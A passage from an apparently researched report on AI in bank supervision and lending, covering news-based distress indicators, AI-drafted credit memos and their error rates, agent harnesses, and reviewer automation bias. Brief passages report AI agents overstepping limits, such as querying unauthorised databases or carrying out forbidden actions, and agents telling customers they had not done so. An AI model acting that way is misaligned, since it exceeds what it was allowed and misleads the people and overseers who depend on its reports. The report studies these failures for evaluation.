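The comparison between models is just as uncertain. Logistic regression caught only three fewer events than the boosted trees. If the trees caught the same three events as logistic regression and three more, those three extra events are the only evidence for their higher hit rate. If the two models were equally good, three such events would all favor the same model one time in four. Kouris and colleagues suggest that logistic regression did poorly because it is too simple to capture how news relates to distress, but a difference this small could be chance.

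The published figures are also inconsistent. The paper defines balanced accuracy as the average of the hit rate and the share of healthy observations left unflagged. The random forest's counts give 83.2%, but the paper reports 72.7%. By the paper's counts, the support vector machine, a method that draws a boundary between two groups, caught three events with no false alarms. That would make it by far the best tool for a short list, but its reported balanced accuracy implies about 80 false alarms. The counts and accuracies may come from different thresholds or different runs, so the counts need checking before anyone relies on them.

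### Why the developers accept so many false alarms

Kouris and colleagues chose to prioritize the hit rate over precision because an investigation can dismiss a false alarm, but if the system misses a troubled bank, nobody takes the measures that could limit the damage.

This argument is reasonable if flags take little time to investigate. Under the loss function used for models of accounts, the boosted trees, with 487 false alarms and six hits, beat having no model only if a miss is more than about 81 times as bad as a false alarm. For the neural network, the figure is about 55. An analyst who already follows a bank might dismiss a flag in an hour, and a repeated flag would take less time. A missed failure can cost billions, so both conditions are probably met. But the argument assumes that analysts keep investigating carefully after months of false alarms. It also doesn't justify preferring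 the boosted trees to the neural network, which had the same six hits and 159 fewer false alarms.

### Choices that affect Cassandra's score

The training years contain only 51 distress observations among 9,852. To give the models more examples, the team used Borderline-SMOTE, an oversampling method. It takes a real distress case that is hard to tell apart from healthy ones and creates artificial cases on the line between it and similar distress cases. This added about 6,480 artificial cases and raised the share of distress in the training data from 0.5% to 40%. The team rightly left the test data unchanged. The artificial cases lie between the 51 real ones, so they contain no information about new kinds of failure.

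Oversampling also makes the model's probabilities far too high. If the artificial cases resemble real ones, this can be corrected by multiplying the model's odds by 51/6,532, the number of real distress cases divided by the number of distress cases after oversampling. An output of 50%, or odds of one to one, then becomes a probability of about 0.8% at the base rate of the training years and about 0.2% at the lower base rate of the test years. The published charts of banks' "probability of distress" are therefore useful for comparing banks and following trends, but the levels are too high to be read literally.

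The team also removed banks with fewer than ten headlines in the 60 days before a distress event. A supervisor could not apply this rule, because it requires knowing that the event is coming. The rule also removes the cases that a news model is most likely to miss. Of the 94 distress events the team identified, 76 remained after this and another exclusion, and the modelling data contain 65. If the test years had included two more events at little-reported banks and the model had missed both, its hit rate would have been 6 out of 9, or 67%. Kouris and colleagues acknowledge that Cassandra works less well when coverage is low, and they suggest adding news in languages other than English. For now, the system is probably least useful for small local banks.

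Mergers and acquisitions, which make up 17 of the 92 events in the paper's breakdown by cause, are another problem. Some mergers are rescues, such as UBS's purchase of Credit Suisse, but sound banks can also merge. Lang and colleagues counted a merger only if the target was weak or the buyer received state aid. The Cassandra paper describes distress as a negative event but gives no such test for mergers. The press often reports on merger talks for weeks before a deal, so a model could score a hit by picking up deal rumours. With seven events in the test, one or two such hits would greatly affect the result.

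The final version of Cassandra averages the boosted trees and the neural network. The team chose these two after comparing all six models on the test years, which makes their test results too favourable. The paper shows charts of individual banks for the combined model but gives no count of hits and false alarms. One chart shows the estimated risk at the National Bank of Greece rising well before its rescues in 2012 and 2015, but both rescues fall within the training years, so the chart is poor evidence of forecasting ability.

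Credit Suisse, which collapsed in March 2023, is a better example. Cassandra's estimate climbed rapidly from early 2021 and kept rising through 2022. But supervisors could read the same headlines about losses and job cuts themselves, and a two-year rise gave little idea of when the bank would fail. Kouris and colleagues leave it to future studies to combine the news with financial data, so it is still unknown how much headlines add to a model that already uses the bank's accounts.

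### SPOT and risks to the whole economy

The ECB's news-based SPOT indicator covers the euro area economy and doesn't estimate the risk of any single bank. SPOT stands for "severity and probability of triggers", where a trigger is an event that could set off a crisis, such as a war or a sudden loss of confidence. Kellner, Lang and colleagues built the indicator from about a million *Financial Times* articles published between January 2005 and May 2026, and describe it in *A SPOT in the dark*, a working paper of July 2026.

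GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, processed the articles in three steps, each with its own prompt. It first removed the 39% of articles that it judged not to be mainly about the economy or finance. It then kept only those it judged to point to an event that could severely harm the euro area economy or its financial system within a year, which left about 146,000 articles. For each of these, it rated the event's probability and severity from 0 to 3 and gave its likely timing and source.

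An article's score is its probability multiplied by its severity, and articles without a trigger score zero. For example, the model rated an April 2025 article about Donald Trump's tariffs 3 on both scales, so it scored 9. SPOT is the average score across all economic and financial articles in a month, smoothed over three months. Over the whole period, about 22% of articles contained a trigger, and those with a trigger scored 4.72 on average, which gives a SPOT value of about 1.

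SPOT peaks around the start of the 2008 financial crisis, the euro area debt crisis, the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. These peaks are weak evidence, because newspapers write about a crisis once it has begun. Kellner and colleagues therefore also tested whether SPOT helps to estimate the 10th percentile of future GDP growth, the level that growth should fall below only one time in ten. They measured error with tick loss, which adds 0.9 for each percentage point by which growth falls below the estimate and 0.1 for each point above it.

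Adding SPOT indicators to a model with current growth and a measure of financial vulnerability reduced this error by more than 6% one quarter ahead and more than 10% one year ahead. SPOT did better than established measures of financial stress, geopolitical risk and policy uncertainty. The gain was about two percentage points larger when the model allowed triggers to matter more in a vulnerable economy. This test is more demanding than the chart, but it measures how well the models fit data from 2005 to 2024, a period that includes two crises that began in finance. Forecasts of later years could be less accurate.

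The choice of language model has a large effect on which articles count as triggers. Kellner and colleagues gave the same sample of 100 articles per month to four models:

| Model | Articles marked as triggers | Share of GPT-4o-mini's triggers also marked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.2% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 13.4% | 37.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 10.8% | 38.0% |
| GPT-4o | 7.8% | 31.0% |

The larger GPT-4o rejected more than two-thirds of the triggers that GPT-4o-mini had found. GPT-4o-mini had also marked almost everything that GPT-4o marked, so the models seem to differ mainly in how strict they are. The resulting indicators still move together, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.88 between GPT-4o-mini's version and the others, although this agreement doesn't show which model is right. An analyst can therefore place some trust in the direction of SPOT but not in its level. An authority that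 sets an alarm at a certain value would have to recalculate the history and reset the alarm whenever it changes the language model.

### Word lists compared with language models

Word lists need little computing power, and anyone can reproduce their results exactly. But they ignore context, so they give the same score to a passage about a deepening contraction and one about an easing contraction, because both contain the word "contraction". *From dictionaries to AI* (Fell, Gardó and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods on the 43 issues of the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* published from 2004 to 2025.

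The first method was a list of 391 words, 295 of them negative. The second was FinBERT, a transformer neural network that interprets each word in context and classifies each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. The third was a GPT model prompted first to identify sentences that make a judgement about financial risk, and then to classify the risk as rising or falling. About half the sentences made such a judgement. For each issue, Fell and colleagues subtracted the positive share from the negative share.

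The results of the three methods were closely correlated, at 0.84 between the word list and FinBERT, 0.82 between the word list and the GPT model, and 0.73 between FinBERT and the GPT model. A word list seems nearly as informative as the newer methods for following the general tone of a long report over twenty years. This is plausible because errors in reading individual sentences partly cancel out in a long text, and all three methods pick up the large swings around crises.

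Word lists may not be good enough for monitoring banks. The ECB's reviews are long, carefully edited texts, whereas a small bank may have three headlines in a month, one of them about falling bad loans. Fell and colleagues also warn that their GPT results are not a benchmark of accuracy and that the three methods measure slightly different things. They recommend using these tools as cross-checks that complement expert judgement.

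### When the training text contains the outcome

A language model's training text may include later reports of how the events in a backtest turned out, a problem that ordinary statistical models don't have. For example, a model may give a 2007 headline about Lehman Brothers a lower score because its training text covers the bank's bankruptcy in 2008. The backtest would then make the system look better than it would have been in 2007, when nobody had that information.

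Cassandra is exposed to this problem because its versions of Llama and Mistral date from 2023, so their training text could cover most of the period that the headlines come from. Kouris and colleagues separated the training and test years for their forecasting models, but that doesn't change what the language models had already learned. The boosted trees rely most on scores from ready-made models, mainly Mistral. The neural network relies more on the in-house scorers, so its result is probably less affected. But if the team labelled the 10,000 headlines for those scorers after the events, hindsight may have influenced the labels.

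For SPOT, Kellner and colleagues told the model to use only the article and ignore later information. This instruction may stop a model from mentioning later events, but it is hard to know whether it also stops those events from influencing a score from 0 to 3.

They therefore compared GPT-4o-mini with GPT-5-mini, whose training text ends later. If knowledge of outcomes affected the classifications, the two models should disagree more in the months that only GPT-5-mini's training text covers. The models agreed on 83.5% of articles before GPT-4o-mini's cut-off date, 82.5% between the two cut-off dates and 82.9% after GPT-5-mini's. This is reassuring, but the test is not very sensitive. Because most articles contain no trigger, two models that marked articles at random, at the same rates as these two, would agree about 70% of the time. A change in the scores of a few important articles before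 a crisis would also barely affect the average agreement.

SPOT's rise in spring 2026, during the war in the Middle East, is better evidence because GPT-4o-mini's training text ends in October 2023 and cannot have included the outcome. The rise shows that the indicator responds to events that weren't in the model's training text, but it doesn't show that the indicator would have risen as much before the 2008 crisis without hindsight.

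The same doubt applies to the comparison by Fell and colleagues. The GPT model found more risk than the other two methods did in the ECB reviews published before the 2008 crisis. Fell and colleagues attribute the model's sharper signals to the prompt, which instructs it to ignore purely descriptive sentences. They may well be right, but knowledge of the crisis from the training text would produce the same pattern.

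Researchers could remove names and dates from the articles and see whether the scores change, or use language models whose training text ends before the events. The cleanest test is to run a system on new articles and record its forecasts before anyone knows the outcome, but this would be slow for bank distress. Cassandra's test years had seven events in 53 months, and at that rate it would take more than 30 years to collect 50.

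### Social media and deposit flight in March 2023

A two-month forecast is of little help against a run that takes a day. Depositors withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in one day, according to Axios' *Twitter fueled run on Silicon Valley Bank, new paper finds* (2023). The bank's supervisors knew it had serious weaknesses before it collapsed on 10 March.

Tweets would have given some warning of the run on Silicon Valley Bank, but only just before it began. Cookson and Schiller (2023), in *Twitter played a role in the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank*, found that tweets with the bank's stock ticker, which is mostly of interest to investors, jumped at around 9 a.m. Eastern time on 9 March. Tweets that used the bank's ordinary name followed about two and a half hours later, so a system that searched only for the name would have detected the surge late.

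*Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst* (Cookson, Fox and colleagues, 2023) examined whether banks discussed more on Twitter fared worse in the early 2023 bank run. In the August 2025 revision, banks with high Twitter exposure before the run lost 4.3 percentage points more of their stock market value during it. Among banks with the usual risk factors for a run, those with more exposure also had larger deposit outflows in the first quarter of 2023. The June 2023 version estimated the extra stock market loss at 6.6 points for the third of banks with the most exposure. The two versions may define high exposure differently, but the newer estimate is more conservative.

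In the revision, heavy Twitter attention over the previous four hours predicted further stock losses, especially at banks that were already vulnerable to a run. How much people tweeted about a bank and how widely others shared those tweets made its vulnerabilities worse, but negative sentiment did not. Fortune (2023) had described the first version as comparing banks' stock returns with the number of negative tweets about them. A monitor that reports only average tone would miss the more useful signal, since many worried questions may sound neutral.

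Whether social media increases deposit outflows in general is less clear. Fascione, Jacoubian and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the App?*, examined extreme deposit outflows separately from ordinary ones and found that online banking makes extreme outflows moderately larger, while social media has no additional effect. Silicon Valley Bank may have been different because many of its depositors came from one community of start-ups and investors who followed each other online. Most banks have a more varied clientele. Being able to move money within minutes may matter at every bank, but tweets may matter mainly where depositors already know each other.

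Researchers also can't yet estimate a false alarm rate from Twitter data. The 5.4 million tweets in the first version cover about ten weeks around one crisis, from the start of 2023 to 14 March. Researchers would have to count surges in tweets during ordinary years to find out how often a surge isn't followed by bank distress. Fell and colleagues add that social media data are noisy and open to manipulation.

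Payments data can reveal a run more directly than tweets because they show money leaving a bank. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026) reports that Cipriani and colleagues used high-frequency payments data to identify 22 banks with run-like outflows in March 2023. Tweets might still give an hour or two of extra warning, but this is useful only if someone is ready to act on it immediately.

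## AI-drafted credit analysis: use at banks and tests of accuracy

Language models now draft credit memos at some large banks, and bankers edit the drafts before anyone approves a loan. In a large test of similar documents, 1% to 2% of claims contradicted the sources, but about four drafts in ten contained at least one such claim. The banks have published targets and some reports of time saved, but hardly anything about errors.

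### How software drafts a credit memo

At DBS, Southeast Asia's largest bank by assets, a chain of roughly 70 to 80 AI agents assembles memos for loans to large corporate customers, according to the bank's chief data and transformation officer, Nimish Panchmatia, in Computer Weekly's *DBS holds off on letting AI agents run on their own*. finews.asia's *DBS Rolls Out Agentic AI to 1'500 Bankers* reports that the agents perform more than 70 different tasks, so each agent probably has one narrow job.

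Drafting a credit analysis starts with gathering documents, which for one client might include a 120-page annual report, a sustainability report of similar length, industry research, news and the bank's own notes. The software then has to find the relevant passages. *CredWise* (Tiwari, 2026) tested this step in a prototype for consumer loans, using 28 questions about a lending policy. The best search method ranked the correct passage first for 26 questions and in the top five for all 28. But the questions covered only nine sections of one policy, and a corporate client's file is far larger and messier.

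Next, the software copies revenue, profit and debt from a borrower's accounts into a standard table so that years and companies can be compared. Bankers call this financial spreading. *Governing Generative AI Across Financial Institutions* (2026) lists spreading among the commercial lending tasks that language models can assist with, along with extracting covenants, which are loan conditions such as a ceiling on debt. Spreading goes wrong if the software takes a number from the neighbouring row or the previous year, or reads thousands as millions.

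The system uses these figures to compute ratios, such as debt to earnings, and compares them with those of similar companies. Ordinary code is better suited to this arithmetic than a language model, but the ratios will still be wrong if the figures are wrong. The comparison also depends on which companies count as peers, as in anomaly detection.

A language model then turns the ratios and passages into prose. Each statement should link to the document and page that support it. In some systems, the model adds the links as it writes, so it can cite a real page that doesn't support the claim. Other systems store every figure with its source and insert both into the text automatically, which prevents this mistake for the numbers but not for the sentences around them.

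Automatic checks can run at any stage. McKinsey's *The future is agentic* describes a design in which one layer of agents reads, calculates and drafts, a second checks for missing data, contradictions and breaches of the bank's policy, and a third combines the results. DBS limits the number of steps in a chain and checks the work between stages, because failures in long chains are hard to trace. Errors also add up. If each memo involved 70 tasks and each task were done correctly 99% of the time, only about half of all memos would be free of error.

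McKinsey estimates that checks like these, for quality assurance and traceability, may occupy 30–50% of an agent network, according to *Agentic AI can cut banks’ transaction monitoring workload by up to 50%*, a syndicated news report in The Tribune. In a network the size of DBS's, that would be 21 to 40 agents. The estimate is a consultant's judgement from work on suspicious transactions, so it is only a rough guide for credit memos.

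Finally, the system passes the draft to a person. Panchmatia says that DBS's drafts are not ready for approval at this point. The relationship manager, who looks after the client, questions the system in a chat window and asks it to justify its conclusions and produce evidence. The answers are useful if they lead back to a document, but further argument from the same software is not an independent check.

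### Targets and results at banks

DBS announced on 19 August 2026 that it had rolled the system out to about 1,500 relationship managers and credit risk managers after a pilot with 150 staff, according to The Asian Banker's *DBS deploys agentic AI in corporate credit*. DBS says that credit memos and related work can take up to 40% of a relationship manager's time, and it wants to cut that by at least 30%. For a manager who spends the full 40%, a 30% cut would free about five hours in a 40-hour week.

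That figure is a target. DBS's *CEO Tan Shu Shan on how agentic AI is transforming the bank* also lists memo-writing as a major improvement already observed, but this is the company's own claim. Neither Computer Weekly nor finews.asia reports the time saved or the errors found in the pilot. A pilot with 150 people could have measured both if some staff had written memos the old way and credit specialists had checked all the memos without knowing who or what had drafted them.

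Panchmatia's evidence of quality is anecdotal. He says the agents' output sometimes includes points that bankers would not think of straight away, such as what a client's competitors are doing in other markets, and that clients have liked some of these ideas. Good ideas in a memo are not evidence that its figures, such as the client's debt, are correct.

He is more cautious about letting the agents act alone. He roughly estimates that AI capabilities are advancing five times as fast as the means of controlling agents. He worries that an agent will take shortcuts, such as querying two databases for a faster answer when its instructions allow only one. He says this has happened elsewhere in the industry but not at DBS.

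Deutsche Bank's chief risk officer, Marcus Chromik, told McKinsey that AI agents help the bank's credit officers draft analyses, and that financial analysis and business risk were among the first uses the bank considered. He reports quicker decisions for clients, more consistent drafts and earlier signs of problems, because the checks run during drafting. He says the work is at an early stage and gives no figures.

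McKinsey reports that one unnamed financial institution halved the time needed for financial-risk analyses, and that systems with several agents raise productivity by 40–80% per use case. The first figure is a reported result, while the second is a range from McKinsey's experience with clients. McKinsey doesn't explain how it measured either, and it has a commercial interest in the answer because it advises banks on such projects. Neither figure measures accuracy, so an analysis that took half the time but had twice the errors would count as a success on both.

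Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise scepticism about claims of AI adoption at banks because there is no clear definition of an agentic bank and no good way to measure the return. *MortarBench* (2026) notes that mortgage lenders have begun using agents, but the industry has no standard benchmark for them.

### Three errors in one paragraph

Suppose that in October 2026 a bank's system drafts the following paragraph about Halden, an invented manufacturer of pumps that wants to borrow more:

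> Halden's debt is moderate. At the end of 2025, net debt was 3.0 times EBITDA, below the limit of 3.5 in its loan agreement. Sales rose 6% in 2025, and the largest customer accounts for 18% of sales. The company can service the proposed loan from its operating cash flow.

Lenders use EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation) as a rough measure of the cash a business earns. Every number in the paragraph links to a source page that shows the number or its inputs.

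The first ratio has the wrong denominator. Halden's net debt is €48 million and its EBITDA is €12 million, so the ratio is 4.0 and the company has broken its loan agreement. The system divided by €16 million, the "adjusted EBITDA" in a management presentation. That figure leaves out restructuring costs, an adjustment the loan agreement doesn't allow.

The customer figure is out of date. It comes from the annual report for 2024, and the report for 2025 puts the largest customer's share at 31%.

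The paragraph also omits a risk. According to a note in the accounts, Halden must repay a €30 million bond in March 2027, and it has far too little cash to do so.

| Error | What the link opens | Does the link expose the error? | What else could expose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong denominator | A management slide showing €16 million | Only to a reader who knows how the loan agreement defines EBITDA | Code that applies the agreement's definition |
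| Outdated figure | The annual report for 2024 | Yes, if the reader looks at the year as well as the number | A rule that the system must use the latest report |
| Omitted bond | Nothing, because no sentence mentions the bond | No | A compulsory section on debts falling due, or a person who reads the accounts without the draft |

Only the outdated figure is easy to spot from its link, but a hurried reader may see "18%" on the page and move on. The other two errors matter more for the decision. Together, the three errors make the borrower look like a moderate risk, when it has broken its covenant, depends heavily on one customer and has a large repayment due within six months.

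*From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) has a more detailed list, which sorts errors in AI summaries of financial texts into ten types. Five concern plain facts: the wrong company, a wrong number, a wrong date or order of events, a lost "not" and an invented detail. The other five are an invented cause, an unsupported inference, two claims merged into one, a dropped qualifier and an over-generalisation. All ten are faults in something the summary contains, so none of them would cover an omission like Halden's missing bond.

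### The Australian trial of 2024

In early 2024 the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial markets, had Amazon Web Services test whether a language model could summarise public submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. ASIC staff and the model, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, summarised the same five submissions, and assessors scored the summaries without being told which ones a machine had written. The human summaries scored 81% and the AI summaries 47%, a result that critics of the technology still cite. The assessors found that the AI summaries often missed a submission's point or context, and they thought that using them could create extra work because someone would have to check them against the originals.

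The trial was small, with only five documents and one model, and its score is now out of date. Llama 2 could take in about 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, so a long submission would not fit. In a test of investment memos published in 2026, each memo drew on an estimated 294,000 tokens of source documents, about 70 times Llama 2's limit.

The Australian trial's design remains more relevant than its score. The trial compared machines with people on the same task and hid the origin of each text from the assessors. The newer tests of drafted financial analysis described below have no human-written documents for comparison, so they can show how often a system is wrong but not whether an analyst working to a deadline would have done better.

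### Few wrong claims, many affected memos

The most informative test for credit drafting used investment memos. In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) had four AI systems each write a memo on 30 large listed companies for each of the 12 quarters from 2023 to 2025, producing 1,440 memos. Each system received the company's official filings and earnings release for the quarter, plus presentations or call transcripts where available. Using only these documents, it had to write 900 to 1,200 words and a table of key figures.

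Software then split the memos into 77,272 claims and compared each one with the same documents. It counted a claim as contradicted only if the evidence concerned the same company, period, unit and definition, so a quarterly profit figure couldn't contradict an annual one.

The table gives the results, and its fifth column is calculated from the published rates. If each of *n* claims in a memo had the same independent chance *p* of being wrong, the share of memos with at least one wrong claim would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

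| System | Claims per memo | Claims contradicted | Memos with at least one | Expected if errors were independent | Contradicted claims per affected memo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 63.2 | 1.77% | 36.9% | 68% | 3.02 |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 49.8 | 1.28% | 40.6% | 47% | 1.57 |
| DeepSeek (V4-Pro) | 48.4 | 1.17% | 40.3% | 43% | 1.41 |
| Qwen (3.8-flash) | 53.3 | 1.19% | 41.1% | 47% | 1.54 |

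With about 50 claims in a memo, even a low error rate affects many memos. If errors were independent, the rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for 95% of memos to contain no contradicted claims. Codex had the highest share of wrong claims but the fewest affected memos, because its errors clustered. In 25 of its 360 memos, at least six claims were wrong. Clustering helps reviewers, because finding one error in a Codex memo gives them reason to check the rest carefully. The other systems' affected memos typically contain a single wrong claim among about 50.

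Across all four systems, 73% of the contradicted claims gave a wrong figure and 15% a wrong growth calculation. Arithmetic was therefore the smaller problem, and while a calculator can fix a wrong growth rate, it can't detect a figure taken from the wrong row or year. The remaining 134 contradicted claims wrongly stated that a company had not disclosed something, and Codex made all but two of them. Without these statements, Codex's error rate would be 1.19%, about the same as the other systems'.

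A Codex memo on the retailer Home Depot illustrates several of these faults. It lists growth in comparable sales as "not disclosed" in three sections, although the earnings release gives an increase of 0.8%. Under the latest quarter's results, it reports building-materials sales of $52.8 billion, more than the whole company's sales of $39.7 billion. The $52.8 billion is almost certainly the annual figure. The same section gives a 0.3% fall in decor sales and then states that no listed driver declined. A reader could catch the last two errors from the memo alone but would need the earnings release to catch the first.

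An investment practitioner who read some of the memos closely found four recurring kinds of error: claims about events outside the reporting period, figures with the wrong size or sign, figures taken from the wrong place in the right document, and confusion between related concepts, such as operating cash flow and free cash flow. Halden's wrong denominator is an error of the last kind.

People reviewed 200 of the claims that the software had marked as contradicted and agreed with the software on 188 (94%), so the counts include a few false positives. Any errors that the software missed would make the true error rate higher. Luo and colleagues also audited claims marked as correct, but their preprint has blank placeholders where the results should be, so the number of missed errors is unknown.

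Drafting may also be harder at a bank than in the test. Large American companies publish audited accounts in a standard form, while a mid-sized private borrower may send unaudited figures and a scanned lease. Credit memos also need judgements about collateral and covenants that the investment memos did not include. But stronger models released since the test may make fewer errors.

At published prices, writing a memo cost about $1.50 with GPT-5.5 and about four cents with the Qwen model. At a minute per claim, a person would need about an hour to check each Codex memo, so review probably accounts for most of the cost of a reliable memo. Luo and colleagues point out that Anthropic's example agents for financial services hold every output for human sign-off but do not systematically check claims against their sources, so the reviewer has to do that work.

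### Unsupported claims and omissions

The software could neither confirm nor contradict about 7% of the claims, roughly four per memo. Some of these are probably true but worded in a way the rules failed to match. Others concern events after the reporting period, which the documents don't cover. The model may have picked these up from its training text. Because nothing in the documents contradicts such a claim, it doesn't count as an error in the main results, even if the memo's whole outlook depends on it. A credit memo should give a source for any such claim or leave it out, even if the claim is true.

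The test starts from the claims that a memo makes, so it does not count omissions. Other evidence suggests that omissions are common. Luo and colleagues cite FinanceGym, a benchmark that scores long financial reports against experts' lists of what a good report should contain, on which even leading systems earn less than half of the available points. *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents* (2026) examined a much simpler task, keeping notes on shared expenses. It found that leaving out transactions was the most common error in an agent's notes, ahead of recording them twice or inventing them.

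McKinsey found the opposite in its clients' systems, according to The Tribune: AI-written reports on suspicious transactions were more complete than analysts' reports when measured against a fixed checklist. Both findings can be right. Software doesn't skip items out of boredom, so it should do well on anything the checklist names. Halden's bond would appear in the draft if the template required a section on debts falling due. A risk peculiar to one borrower, such as a lawsuit over a single product, is less likely to have its own line in a template.

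### The same borrower in different words

A bank would expect the same borrower to get the same rating every time. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, tested this with a deliberately easy case. Their borrower earns €60,000 a year, pays €24,000 a year on debts and has missed no payments. The prompt defined debt payments between 30% and 50% of income as medium risk and above 50% as high risk. This borrower's payments are 40% of income, so the right answer is medium.

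Garcia-Lorite, of the Spanish bank BBVA, and Merino asked a small Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the question in five wordings. They ran each wording 100 times at three settings of randomness in the model's word choice. The results depended strongly on the wording, and the model sometimes rated the borrower as high risk. Telling it to review the ratio before answering did not reliably help and sometimes made the results worse.

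One version of the prompt asked for the rating first and the explanation afterwards. In some answers, the model began with "High risk", calculated the ratio as 40% and then corrected the rating to medium. A person reading to the end would get the right rating, but software that copied the first line into a database would store the wrong one. The order is a likely cause, because the model had to give a rating before writing out the calculation. A drafting system can avoid this by computing the ratio and applying the thresholds in code, so that the model only has to describe the result.

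Some changes to a prompt's wording do not matter. *EconEvals* (2025) tried 36 versions of a prompt on six large models in a test of economic patience and found no significant effect. However, the versions differed only in the names of the people they mentioned, a much smaller change than asking for an answer in a different order. In *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (2026), telling a GPT model to act as a credit expert instead of a borrower did not improve its predictions of consumer loan outcomes. Adding the prediction of a conventional statistical model did, which suggests that better information helps more than assigning the model an expert role.

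A language model can also reverse correct information it was given. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built a system that estimates the risk of default on consumer loans, calculates how much each factor raised or lowered the estimate, and passes the four most important factors to a language model to explain. In one case they audited, the model wrote that three of the four had raised the risk when they had lowered it, although the prompt gave the correct directions. This is a single case with a very small model of 2.7 billion parameters, so it doesn't indicate how often larger models make this mistake, but it shows that correct inputs and strict instructions don't guarantee a correct text. Pratama and Tseng conclude that a system must check the text after the model has written it. Checking the directions is easy to automate, by extracting each factor and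 its direction from the text and comparing them with the list in the prompt.

### The same model in different software

Engineers call the software around a model its harness. It determines which documents the model receives, which tools it can use and what happens to its output. Two banks can use the same model and get drafts of very different quality because their harnesses differ.

In *Better Deck or Different Judge?*, Gibert, Despujols and Rochet (2026) compared presentations that a 27-billion-parameter model produced with their own harness and with only a short prompt. They used 17 tasks from corporate and investment banking, five of them credit reviews. In the harness, ordinary code first calculates the figures and stores each one with its unit, period and, where available, its source and formula. The model writes a placeholder where a number should go, and the software fills it in.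 If the model itself writes "about 3.0x", a check rejects the sentence because it contains a digit from outside the store. Other checks look for contradictions, such as a title that describes a fall when the stored figures show a rise.

Five AI judges scored the slides' text, without the design, out of 95 points. They rated the harness version 20.4 to 33.6 points higher on average, and every judge preferred it in all 17 tasks. In a separate comparison of the full slides, the largest content gain was in consistency and traceability, which the stored figures should improve. The small model with the harness also scored about as well as Claude Opus, a much stronger model, did with a short prompt. This matters to banks that can't use the strongest commercial models because they want to keep client data on their own computers.

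These gains are probably too large to be noise, but the scores are unreliable. Claude Sonnet gave one set of presentations an average of 86.8 points, then gave the identical files 73.8 five days later. Gibert and colleagues could not identify the cause. No banker rated the documents, so the scores reflect only the preferences of AI judges. Gibert and colleagues had also improved the harness over eight rounds on the same 17 tasks, partly in response to an AI judge's criticism, while the model without it got one attempt. Some of the text came from fixed templates. The advantage would probably be smaller on new tasks.

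Adding more agents does not make up for flawed inputs. In *When Stress Becomes Signal*, de la Chica, Vera and Rodíguez (2026), who work at Santander's AI lab, tested five arrangements of agents on the analysis of risks at invented banks. One used a single agent. Others used specialists, a debate between an optimist and a pessimist, or several analysts whose views another agent combined. They wrote 50 clean tasks, then made 500 harder versions by adding contradictory claims, excess detail, ambiguous references and outdated figures.

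An automatic judge's scores were about a third lower on tasks with contradictions and stale data than on clean tasks, in every arrangement. The drop was smallest for the single agent (31.8%) and largest for the group of independent analysts (35.4%). Part of the drop may come from the scoring, because the judge deducts points for ignoring contradictions and stale data, and the clean tasks contained neither. Even so, four analysts who all read the same outdated figure cannot correct one another. Troubled borrowers' files are more likely than most to contain contradictions and late accounts, so drafts may be least reliable for the loans where errors cost the most.

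A second model that reviews the first one's work helps, within limits. In *The Harness Is the Model*, Huyut (2026), who works at the Turkish bank Kuveyt Türk, tested four models in five harnesses on 156 cases at a simulated retail bank. The agents had to follow rules on matters such as refunds and cancelled loans, so the results apply to credit memos only by analogy. Unlike the studies with AI judges, this one used fixed rules to score each agent's actions and messages.

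One model handled 82.1% of cases correctly in the worst harness and 93.6% in the best. For another model, the harness made no detectable difference. In the reviewer harness, a second copy of the same model had to approve every action and message. This cut rule violations from 9.6% to 6.4% of cases without making the agents refuse more legitimate requests, but the system processed about 1.8 times as much text.

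The reviewer made no difference to one common error. Customers may withdraw from a loan within 14 days of signing, and the models often miscounted the days. They handled 66.7% of the withdrawal cases correctly both with and without the reviewer, probably because the reviewer miscounted in the same way. Counting the days in code would remove this error. A bank that has one model draft its memos and a copy of that model check them should expect the copy to miss some of the first model's mistakes, for instance about which items count as debt.

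Huyut also found that in 26% of the violations, the agent carried out a forbidden action but told the customer it had not. This part of the study was exploratory and relied on two AI judges with a human check. A drafting system could similarly state that a figure comes from the 2025 accounts when, according to its log, it opened only the 2024 accounts. A banker who read the memo without the log would have no reason to doubt it.

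## Experiments on people who review machine output

People who review a machine's output catch some of its errors, miss others and sometimes overrule it when it is right. They do best when they have information that the machine lacks. Experiments with bank examiners are hard to find, so the evidence comes mainly from lenders, bankers, auditors and doctors.

### Why a reviewer may miss an error

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of mistake caused by automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when a loan officer approves the draft that put Halden's debt at 3.0 times EBITDA. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when an analyst overlooks a troubled bank that the early-warning model missed.

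Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first number or judgement a person sees. A reviewer who has just read that Halden's debt is moderate may look for confirmation in the accounts. A finished draft probably anchors people more than a single score does, because it also settles which topics the memo covers.

Time pressure limits how much even a sceptical reviewer can check. Suppose a memo contains 50 claims, each takes a minute to check, and the reviewer has 15 minutes. A reviewer who picks claims at random will find at most 30% of the wrong ones on average. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, reports that Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, says human overseers often have tight schedules and many cases.

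When drafting software is good, reviewers may also gradually stop checking its work, because checking seems pointless most of the time. If 2% of claims are wrong and errors are independent, about 82% of ten-claim drafts contain no wrong claim. The chance that ten such drafts in a row are all clean is about one in eight.

Omissions, such as the bond missing from Halden's draft, are even harder to notice. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, explains that other errors are visible on the page, but a reader can find an omission only by recognising what is absent.

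### Lenders who can overrule a credit model

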